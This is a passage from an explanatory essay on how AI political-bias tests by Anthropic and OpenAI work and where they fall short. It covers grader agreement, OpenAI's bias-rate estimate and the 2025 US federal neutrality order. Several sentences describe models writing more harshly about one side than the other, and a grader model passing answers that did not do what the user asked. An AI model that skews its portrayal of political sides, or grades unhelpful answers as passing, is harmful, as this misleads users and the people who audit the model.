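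A high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent on Anthropic's test in April 2026, but only 39.3 per cent for balanced rhetoric when Phan and colleagues tested it without special instructions. Both results can be true because a model can be equally helpful to both sides and still write about them differently.

The choice of grader also matters. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. But most pairs pass, so two graders will often agree by chance. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the two models scored only 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what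 the user had asked. A casting audit with the same flaw could pass a model that writes a fierce attack on Harbour but a bland summary when asked for the same attack on Hill.

OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring casting in one respect, because its charged questions often already assign the roles of victim and villain. One asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum, and another describes the country as being invaded. An answer that adopts and embellishes the user's villain should score badly for amplifying the slant. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

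The test is much less likely to catch a villain that the model chooses. The two Harrow Court paragraphs contain the same facts, mention both sides' losses and state no opinion, so a grader could pass both. OpenAI recognises that bias can lie in what a text emphasises or implies, and a careful grader might count some casting as one-sided coverage. But the casting would only count towards a general score, and nobody could tell from that which party was the villain.

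OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That is a low rate for ChatGPT as a whole, but the rate among political answers could be higher because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1 per cent of responses were political, up to 1 per cent of those could be biased. The estimate also depends on how the test defined bias, so it doesn't measure how rare skewed casting is.

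Anthropic has continued to report results from its test for new models, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, includes no political bias score. Anthropic's prompts are public, so an outside auditor could rerun the narrative ones, label the roles and measure how often a model with a near-perfect score still gives one side the worse villains.

### The US federal requirement

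The US federal government also requires the language models it buys to be neutral and nonpartisan, under an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes the order as barring "woke" AI from federal contracts and requiring systems to demonstrate "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models.

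The order covers only government purchases, but companies often sell agencies the same underlying models that the public uses. Fortune reported that the rules had put pressure on developers across the industry, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

Neither principle sets a standard for casting, and the two can conflict. Ideological neutrality seems closest to treating the sides alike, and truth seeking to following the evidence. In the Quay Street example, a vendor could lower Harbour's villain rate to 80, raise Hill's to the same figure and claim to be neutral, although its model would leave out Harbour's proven responsibility more often than before. An agency that takes both principles seriously would have to ask for both the gap between the parties and the share of reports that name the culprit.
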